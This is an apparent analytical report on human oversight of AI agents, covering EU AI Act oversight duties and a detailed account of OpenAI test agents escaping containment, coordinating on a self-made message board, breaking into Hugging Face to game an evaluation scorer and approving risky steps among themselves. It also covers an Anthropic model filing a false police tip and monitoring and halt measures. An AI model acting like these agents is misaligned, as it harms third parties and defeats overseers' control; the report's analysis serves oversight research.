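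Under the EU AI Act, providers must design for oversight and tell deployers how to carry it out, but Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act does not clearly oblige deployers to set up complex oversight mechanisms. Their reading is disputable, because Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing" the provider's measures, which seems to assume that they will implement them. A regulator could rely on that wording, but a plainer duty would be easier to enforce.

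### The postponement

The high-risk rules were generally due to apply on August 2, 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It moved the date to December 2, 2027 for systems in the Annex III areas and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. It gives two main reasons: the technical standards that would help companies comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

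Some systems will have even longer to comply. If a type and model of system is on the market before the relevant date, the provider can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Developers often replace an agent's underlying model several times a year, so this exemption may be brief for agents if regulators treat a new model as a significant change in design.

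The amendment also weakened a related duty on staff training. Companies that provide or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it sufficiently. They now must take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The separate requirement for competent overseers of high-risk systems remains.

### Whether a capable person is there

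Article 26 lists competence, training, authority and support, but not time. "Support" could include time, though the text does not specify how much. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, raised the problem of limited time when discussing the algorithm behind Gmail's spam protection. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he notes that "the human overseers are on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Some companies have barely started work on human oversight. According to the IAPP, teams asked to document theirs often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough.

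Authority can be just as limited in practice. Like the delivery company's manager before Christmas, a recruiter may have formal permission to stop the hiring system but never use it, because colleagues would then have to read 2,000 applications by hand.

Even an overseer with time and authority has to judge correctly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the general public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Participants received advice from an AI decision aid that was sometimes wrong. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

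An override can therefore make a decision worse, and an overseer's distrust of the machine does not guarantee safety. The cadets' training and experience may have protected them from one error but done little to prevent the other. The experiment also tested only whether people acted on bad advice, not whether they would notice a problem the system had failed to flag. Noticing such problems is much of the job of supervising an agent.

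The interface also affects how well people oversee AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct an error when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. If a hiring system let recruiters accept a ranking with one click but made them write a reason for changing it, they would be able to override the ranking, as Article 14 requires, but would be discouraged from doing so.

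Some evidence does support Article 26's requirement that overseers be competent, at least where an expert considers one recommendation at a time. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Five of the nine had recruited workers on Amazon's crowd-work platform for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker in the studies that gave experts a task from their own work, which included all four that found none.

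As Bainbridge argued, however, competence has a limit when the machine is better at the task. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI working together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. Adding a person reduced performance when the AI alone was better than people, but the combination did better when it was not.

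An overseer may therefore add less to average accuracy as systems improve, and eventually reduce it. An overseer who wrongly overrides ten good decisions but prevents one catastrophic one may still be worth having, and average accuracy over ordinary cases does not measure that benefit. But a company would need to show that its overseer catches the rare severe errors, which is harder than showing that someone with a relevant degree is present.

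### Green's objection

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes a stronger case against oversight duties. It examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and finds two flaws. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight that the policies require. Because the policies are written as if people could, they also legitimise algorithms that an agency should perhaps not use at all.

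According to this argument, when critics object to an algorithm that makes serious mistakes, an agency can answer them by promising that an official will have the final say. This lets the agency adopt the algorithm without improving it. If the algorithm later harms someone, the agency that chose it and the vendor that built it can blame the official for failing to catch the error.

Two American cases illustrate the two halves of the argument. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider an algorithm's risk score when sentencing, partly because the judge remained free to disregard it. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a facial recognition match, and the police chief blamed poor detective work. The detectives' work may well have been poor, but Green argues that a policy that relies on detectives to catch faulty matches should have to be supported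 by evidence that they can.

Wilson and colleagues add that the law can encourage organisations to provide oversight in name only. Some protections in EU data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so an organisation may avoid them by putting a person somewhere in the process, however little that person does.

Article 14 is less exposed to this criticism than many of the policies Green studied. It treats oversight as a safeguard against risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are applied, including those for risk management, accuracy and robustness. It also puts the legal duties on providers and deployers rather than on the individual employee. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that in most cases providers assess their own compliance, and no regulator has to approve a system before it goes on sale. A provider with a weak system can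 therefore decide for itself that human oversight makes up for the weakness.

### Three hundred decisions an hour

The EU proposed the Act in April 2021, before AI agents were in wide use, and lawmakers had a different kind of system in mind. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that all three loop arrangements were designed for a classifier whose output a person receives. A recruiter can prevent a classifier's ranking of applicants from having any effect by ignoring it, but has fewer ways to intervene once an agent has sent the rejection letters.

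Suppose a city's housing office uses an agent to process changes to housing benefit, which is a high-risk use because it falls under essential services. The agent makes 300 decisions an hour. A caseworker needs three minutes to review a decision properly and can therefore review 20 an hour, so reviewing every decision would take 15 caseworkers.

Of the 300 decisions, 290 are easy to reverse, such as asking a tenant for another document or moving a file to a different queue. The other ten are hard to reverse, because the agent either pays arrears into a bank account that somebody has just supplied or gives a tenant's address to a person who says they are the landlord. The office may never recover money sent to a fraudster, and it cannot take back an address given to a violent former partner.

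Suppose also that the agent gets 1% of both kinds of decision wrong, so that it attempts a wrong irreversible action about every ten hours. An overseer who reviews 20 decisions an hour at random before they take effect will see only one in 15 of these mistakes. If the agent must instead hold all ten irreversible actions each hour for approval, the overseer can review them all in half an hour. An overseer who caught 60% of the mistakes, as Yan's participants did in an easier setting, would let one through every 25 hours.

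In the other half hour, the overseer can check ten of the reversible decisions after the fact. At an error rate of 1%, the overseer finds a mistake about once every ten hours, by which time the agent has made about 29 mistakes. If the mistakes have a common cause, the office can trace the rest through its logs and correct them.

Undoing an action works only if nobody has been harmed in the meantime. A clerk can move a misplaced file back in seconds, but if the rent was due on Friday and the file turns up on Monday, the tenant may already have missed a payment. Whether an action is reversible therefore depends on how soon someone notices the mistake, as well as on what the software can undo.

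A stop button has the same weakness. If a fault starts affecting every decision and the overseer notices after 20 minutes, the agent has already made 100 decisions, about three of them irreversible. Pressing the button prevents only later decisions. Stopping the agent may also cause new problems, for example if it was halfway through moving records between two databases.

Gardhouse and colleagues explain why automatic kill switches and rollbacks do not solve this. For a kill switch, someone must specify in advance which events should shut the agent down, which is difficult when the agent works in unfamiliar situations. A rollback requires a clearly defined safe state to return to, and some actions leave none. They also use housing assistance as an example of work with no single correct answer, because decisions must balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. A reviewer may be unable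 to tell an error from a reasonable choice in such work.

They conclude that Article 14 rests on the naive assumption that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions. That criticism seems too sweeping for the housing office, where one person could usefully oversee most decisions after they are made. It is fair for the ten irreversible actions an hour if the agent can take them without waiting.

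### Agents outside the high-risk category

Article 14 will not apply to many agents, because it covers only high-risk systems, and that category depends mainly on what a system is for. An agent sold only for writing software would not normally count as high-risk, even if it works unsupervised overnight and can delete a company's live database. The same agent would count as high-risk if its provider sold it for screening job applicants, even though it might do less damage in a night of that work.

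General-purpose agents are harder to classify. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials, including instructions and contracts. A bare disclaimer would not be enough if those materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. If a customer then changes the system's intended purpose to a high-risk one, the customer legally becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. A small firm that uses a general office agent to screen job applications might take on these duties without realising it.

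Even in the Annex III areas, a provider can conclude that its system poses no significant risk, but it must then document that assessment and register the system. It is often unclear whether a system counts as high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study, conducted before the law's text was final, in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses. They also raise newer questions, such as whether an agent that trains a company's own staff counts as vocational education.

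For AI in regulated products, the European Union has clarified that systems intended solely for convenience, efficiency or automation do not perform a safety function. A component still qualifies as a safety component if its failure would endanger health, safety or property. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with a voluntary code of practice, but these apply mainly to the model's developer and include little on how to oversee an agent while it is working.

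### Making oversight effective, and what it costs

Defenders of human oversight can accept most of this evidence and reply that it describes bad oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose judging oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and dividing the work among people with different jobs. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct a single report, a developer might watch for a decline in the system's accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer might use patient complaints to order retraining. This addresses part of the speed problem, because the developer and the compliance officer do not have to keep up with individual decisions.

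Green would go further and require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using it and provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process. This would put the burden of proof on the organisation that wants the system, but it would cause delay and require public bodies competent to judge the evidence. It would also be hard to apply to a private company's agent that changes several times a year.

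A simple way for the housing office to test an overseer would be to plant known errors among real cases and count how many the overseer catches, as Anthropic did with its testers. If the overseer caught 85 of 100 planted errors, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way. At three minutes a case, the test would take five hours, and the office would have to repeat it as staff and software changed. The office would also learn little about kinds of failure that nobody has thought to plant.

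Better design also has drawbacks. One well-studied method makes people record their own decision before they see the AI's recommendation. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) reports that this reduces over-reliance, but that people prefer and trust designs without this step. The step also takes up much of the time the AI was meant to save. Explanations and other help for the reviewer are not an easy substitute. *Confirmation bias* (2025) concludes from two studies of people judging the output of a mostly correct AI that giving them meaningful assistance is difficult.

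Another approach is to use human attention where it matters most. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) recommends letting AI decide alone in low-risk routine work, requiring human supervision of its proposals when the risk is moderate, and leaving the final decision to people when the risk is high. The housing office does something similar when it holds ten actions an hour for approval. The United Nations panel also favours selective human oversight.

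This approach depends on someone sorting the actions correctly beforehand, and mistakes in the low-risk group go largely unreviewed. A thousand misfiled requests can do more harm than one wrong payment. Actions that still need approval also have to wait for a person. If the housing office's only overseer goes home at five, either the payments stop until morning or the agent has to run without the check that justified its use.

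Limits on speed and scope depend less on anyone's attention. The office could let the agent make at most ten payments an hour to new bank accounts, none above €2,000. A fault in those payments could then cost at most €20,000 an hour, even if the overseer missed it. The office could also delay each payment by a day to give a tenant or a bank time to object. And it could deny the agent access to tenants' addresses, following the principle that a system should have only the access its task requires.

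These limits make honest tenants wait a day and take away some of the speed the office paid for. An office with a growing backlog will be tempted to raise the cap from ten to fifty, and Article 14 sets no maximum that would prevent this. The office also has to enforce the limits with software that the agent cannot change.

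## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past the software limits meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to, and the company took nine days to find out, even though it had monitoring tools, staff on call and a procedure for security incidents. Its staff had also seen signs of the same behaviour in May, in June and less than a week before the attack.

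The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI system can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To pass a task, an agent had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data proving that it had broken into the target program. OpenAI ran the test without many of the safeguards it uses for customers because it wanted to know the most its models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company never meant to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

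### From the first note to the public reports

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report and from Hugging Face's own disclosure.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal service, which grows into an improvised message board |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the board, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
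| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test run need not stop |
| July 4 to 7 | Agents overload the service; OpenAI opens a security incident, rebuilds the service and restarts the tests |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board and regain internet access |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out on July 13 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
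| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI leads it to start stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |
| August 26 | OpenAI and a group of outside investigators publish separate reports |

The outside investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

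OpenAI's agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and copied four private code repositories. They went from a first foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents also broke into OpenAI's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

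Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses AI to pick out real threats from routine security data. The company then had AI agents go through more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. Safety filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used an open-weight model on its own computers.

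Hugging Face shut the agents out about two days after they first got into its systems. The attack spread during a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI's alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 also fell on weekends. Agents keep running on weekends, so a procedure that depends on people has to work when few of them are on duty.

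The attack had lost much of its force before Hugging Face acted. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended the runs, but they could not identify it. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so the shutdown was probably luck.

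### Cheating on a test they could have passed

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) described its models as "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to ExploitGym. In its timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face similarly treats the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the evaluation.

The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, concluded from the agents' written reasoning that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. However, they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

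The evidence for this motive is good but not conclusive. The investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that assigned them, had taken part in the attack. Whether the agents were after the scorer or earlier solutions and records, they were trying to get a good score without doing the task.

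This is reward hacking, the same problem as the delivery agent that scans parcels at the depot door. The test encouraged it by including tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with more computing time per task were also more likely to end up on the board.

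Training had probably made the agents more prone to break-ins. OpenAI found cases in which an agent lacked a tool it needed, broke into another part of its environment instead, and received a reward for finishing the task. One agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing it got hold of the original, copied it and scored well. Rewarding such behaviour makes a model more likely to repeat it, and OpenAI saw this kind of probing increase during one of the training runs behind the research model.

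### Approval without a person

No agent tried to alert a human. When Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 records of agents' work, they found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. One agent noted that reporting exposed passwords was not its task, and another noted that there was no user to tell. Some raised their concerns with other agents on the message board instead.

The agents often recognised that the attack was out of bounds. A few refused to join, including one that called it "clearly unethical". But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. One reasoned that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then carried on because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

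They also developed their own approval procedures, with messages such as HOLD, GO and VETO. These sometimes worked. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access and first put the idea to the board. Another vetoed it as a way of manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the plan.

More often, the procedure gave agents permission that nobody had the authority to give. In a case OpenAI described, an agent hesitated because the user had not asked it to attack Hugging Face. Another agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. Elsewhere, a third agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Someone who checked only whether each step had been approved would have seen no problem with some of this.

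A channel for reporting problems to a person would have been easy to provide, and the agent that saw no user to tell could have used it. It might not have changed much, because few agents thought of telling anyone. OpenAI is now also training its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

### Three warnings

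OpenAI's staff had three chances to see the problem before the attack, but each time it looked like a different problem. In late May, a team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet when they should not have. On June 27, staff received an alert about suspicious traffic inside the research network. On July 5, they were dealing with a service that had broken down.

The June alert is the hardest to explain as a failure to notice, because the responders traced the traffic to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and to move through the network. They still advised that the run could continue, and OpenAI does not give their reasons. The agents were supposed to attack the test's targets, not the network around them, though an alert about hacking could easily seem harmless during a hacking test.

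OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of the July response did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. Yet one team had seen the board in use more than a month earlier, and the on-call staff had identified it the week before. In Chin and colleagues' terms, parts of the organisation could sense the problem, but the information never reached the people making the decisions.

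The response on July 5 was reasonable for an ordinary security breach. Staff took the service offline, cancelled the access the agents had gained, fixed the known weakness and reported it to the software's maker. Rebuilding the service also wiped the message board as a side effect. OpenAI let the tests resume on July 7, with a model it had trained during the weeks when the board and the internet were accessible. The repair had closed one route but had not made the models less likely to look for another, and by July 8 agents had a new board and were online again.

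OpenAI also had monitors that might have caught this. They read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, and flag signs of misbehaviour. They covered many training runs and most of the coding agents that staff used, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this incident. An alert would also have helped only if the response had been better than the one on June 27.

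Almost everything known about how OpenAI's staff responded comes from OpenAI. The outside investigators had agreed to study the agents' behaviour, not the safeguards or the response, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The company has little reason to invent failures, so its admissions are credible, but it may have left others out. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. Legal action by state authorities may reveal more. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident, and the Los Angeles Times reported in November that California had sued the company over the attack.

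### An hour, nine days and two months

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in its cybersecurity testing. It says that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, and that staff stopped the activity within an hour of detecting it.

That hour began when the institute's staff noticed the misbehavior, so it measures how fast they responded, not how long the agents had been misbehaving. OpenAI was not obviously slower by this measure in July, since it says it stopped the active ExploitGym runs shortly after investigating the alert of July 19. The institute's response differs more from OpenAI's on June 27, when OpenAI's staff detected unsanctioned activity and decided to let it continue. The institute also had a much easier job, because a small team can monitor 122 runs but not tens of thousands.

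Detection took far longer in a case at Anthropic. In July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable", Fortune and The Business Times reported in October. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic described this case and others in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In most of them, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, and the tip was marked as spam.

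A single web form is much harder to spot than 700 agents attacking a company, because it does not overload a server or set off a network alarm and may look like any other form. The time to detection is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous an action was. The Philadelphia tip did little harm in two months, while the agents at Hugging Face went from a foothold to administrator-level access in half a day. If the police had believed the false tip, it could have hurt someone well before Anthropic found out.

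OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Its staff had first seen agents online without permission in late May, but the company did not treat the behaviour as something it had to stop until almost eight weeks later. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on July 20, and its staff reported the research models shut down on July 23. They found and shut down one more version on July 29, ten days after the alert.

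### What a 35-second halt can do

OpenAI made its first changes while the investigation was still running. In August, it paused some training for two weeks to strengthen the security of its research systems, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Despite these measures, a research model again gained limited access to the internet. After this was discovered, OpenAI responded by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

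*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, sets out the newer rules. Frontier training now runs with no live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test whether the containment holds. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI must also review a model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. It has introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

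The constant testing matters more than the ban on internet access. The agents in July were not supposed to have internet access either, and a ban works only if the barrier holds. The reviews come too late to prevent an incident like this one, because the research model did its damage during testing, before anyone would have proposed giving it to staff more widely.

In July, OpenAI had the authority to stop its agents but no quick way to find and stop every run, which is partly why the shutdown took until July 29. A central system for halting agents should make this much faster, as long as someone knows which jobs to stop. It would also limit the harm an agent does while staff try to shut down a machine that won't stop cleanly.

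A faster halt does not shorten the time before the order to halt. If OpenAI had needed a full hour to halt the agents once it knew about the attack, cutting that hour to 35 seconds would have shortened the nine days by less than half of one per cent. On June 27, a faster halt would have made no difference, because the staff who could have asked for a halt thought the run should continue.

OpenAI's new rules for responders address this more directly. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is detected. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff would now need a reason to let a run continue, whereas in June they needed one to stop it. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

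If every step took as long as the rules allow, the agents would keep running for about an hour. They needed 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems, so the new rules could have prevented most of the damage. They would not have prevented all of it, because on July 11 Hugging Face's credentials were on the agents' message board 26 minutes after the first leak.

The rules also depend on most alerts being correct. A test that asks agents to hack software will set off many false alarms, and responders who see dozens of them may start dismissing alerts as quickly as programmers click through approval prompts. Automatic shutdown, which OpenAI names as its eventual goal for severe cases, avoids this problem. But a false alarm at night could then end an expensive training run, so the company will be tempted to set the shutdown threshold high.

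Halting a model also does not undo what it has already done. On July 19, a different internal model came across material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. The next day, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Stopping the earlier agents sooner would have left less for the later model to find, but someone would still have had to remove what they left behind.

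### A warning, or ordinary bad security

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that models this capable make loss of control a real possibility. Researchers have worried about this for years. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine with almost any fixed goal has reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both help it reach the goal. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), which Russell wrote with Yoshua Bengio and others, warned that autonomous systems with unwanted goals might form coalitions with other AI systems.

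Much of this fits what happened in July. The agents' assigned goal was to pass a test, yet some began collecting credentials and access because these might be useful to the group. They divided up the work and passed their findings on to agents that would outlast them. If models can do this without anyone intending it, while pursuing a test score, a more capable system with a larger goal could do much more harm.

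The part of Russell's argument about avoiding shutdown fits the incident less well. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the others. Most of these agents had little chance of passing anyway, so they had little to lose. Their behavior is therefore consistent with Russell's argument, but it also makes the incident weak evidence that agents will resist shutdown. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents tried hard to deceive the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed to care about deceiving people.

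Security specialists can explain the attack as a more familiar kind of failure, in which OpenAI ran agents that were very good at hacking in a weakly secured environment with the alarms turned off. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* finds the attacker's speed and autonomy new, but not its techniques. It recommends established remedies, such as isolating whatever runs untrusted code and giving each system only the access it needs.

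OpenAI's technical report partly supports this by describing an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. The agents also lacked the safeguards that customers get. In tests after the incident, adding OpenAI's usual instructions and software controls could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. This better behavior under normal conditions is some reassurance about the products people use.

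But the rest of the record makes it hard to call the July attack an "outlier". The first message came in May, from an agent that was looking for a missing file, not taking a hacking test. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their own models hacked real systems during testing before release. The UK institute saw unsanctioned actions in about one run in twelve, and another OpenAI model reached the internet in September. Unusual test conditions may explain how bad the July attack became, but they do not explain why agents at several organisations keep doing things they were not authorised to do.

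How serious a loss of control this was depends on the definition. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for irreversible loss, and the incident falls far short of that because Hugging Face and OpenAI contained the damage within weeks. Stix and colleagues would probably call it a deviation. OpenAI had lost control of its agents by July 8 under the narrower test of whether the responsible people could direct, constrain or stop the system. It could have stopped them on any of the next eleven days if anyone there had understood what they were doing.

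## Anthropic's safety policy and the promise to slow down

Unlike OpenAI in July, a company may know that its models are becoming dangerous and still have reasons to carry on. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally addressed this problem with a promise to pause the training of more powerful models if the company's safeguards fell behind. No outside body could enforce the promise, so it depended on Anthropic's willingness to restrain itself.

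### Thresholds, and who judges them

Like other safety frameworks, Anthropic's policy sets out the safeguards a model needs for each dangerous capability it has. The company used to group these safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 3, for example, includes filters against dangerous requests, limits on who can use a model without those filters, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

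The third version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has four thresholds. One covers AI that can help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and another covers AI that can help expert teams create new and far worse ones. A third applies when organisations rely on AI so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier. The last covers AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate research in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself. Anthropic currently tests only for faster AI research, because progress there is easier to assess and could bring on all the other dangers sooner.

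Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the benefits of training or releasing it justify the risk. Every three to six months it explains its reasoning in a risk report, with sensitive details removed. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy, and since early 2026 they can also ask informally whether something counts as a breach. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold the company to its public mission, gained further powers in April. According to Anthropic, the trust can now request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the choice of reviewers. Employees and the trust can question the company's judgement, but Anthropic still makes the decision.

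### From a required pause to a permitted one

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise* quotes Anthropic's original commitment, which said the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outstrips its ability to follow its safety procedures. In its summary, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

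Anthropic made smaller changes in between. When it issued version 2.0 of the policy in October 2024, it admitted several lapses, including a round of tests finished three days late and tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then extended the testing interval from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025 it changed a footnote so that the Level 3 security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. The footnote had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

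Version 3.0 replaced the promise to pause on February 24, 2026. For each threshold, it sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and what every frontier developer should do to keep the risk low. The industry-wide recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to follow them only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. A new public roadmap contains further safety goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments".

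In April, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it considers this appropriate. The policy had previously required a pause under certain conditions, but now it only permitted one, which any company is free to do without a policy.

Anthropic justifies the change by pointing to its competitors. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that stopped could no longer do safety research on the best models. Society could end up less safe. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could also have made it in 2023, when it already had competitors.

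People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author led the rewrite of the policy, points out that Anthropic could always revise it. Earlier versions also warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The author concedes that people could easily think Anthropic had committed to pause even if other developers did not, and that the company was responsible for this impression. A critic replying to the post recalls conversations with employees who never mentioned that the commitments depended on other developers, and calls the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also regrets the loss of firm limits, but thinks it more honest to drop a commitment openly than to break it quietly later.

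The old wording allowed an exception, so Anthropic did not break its own rules. But a reader of the summary would not have guessed that the promise depended on what competitors did. The change also came as the promise was about to matter more. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The post's author had been pushing for the change for about a year, so the approaching threshold may not have caused it.

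### Has research doubled in speed?

A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for AI research when it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.1 of the policy specifies that this means progress in what AI systems can do, not in researchers' productivity.

The two readings give very different results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. In informal polls in October, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Anthropic would easily have passed the threshold on a productivity reading. But a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to run, and more code does not necessarily mean better models. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because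 staff put little effort into their answers.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the staff survey's sample size and framing, and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration. In August, Anthropic's next risk report described research as significantly faster with AI. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), however, the company did not yet believe that AI had doubled the pace of the work.

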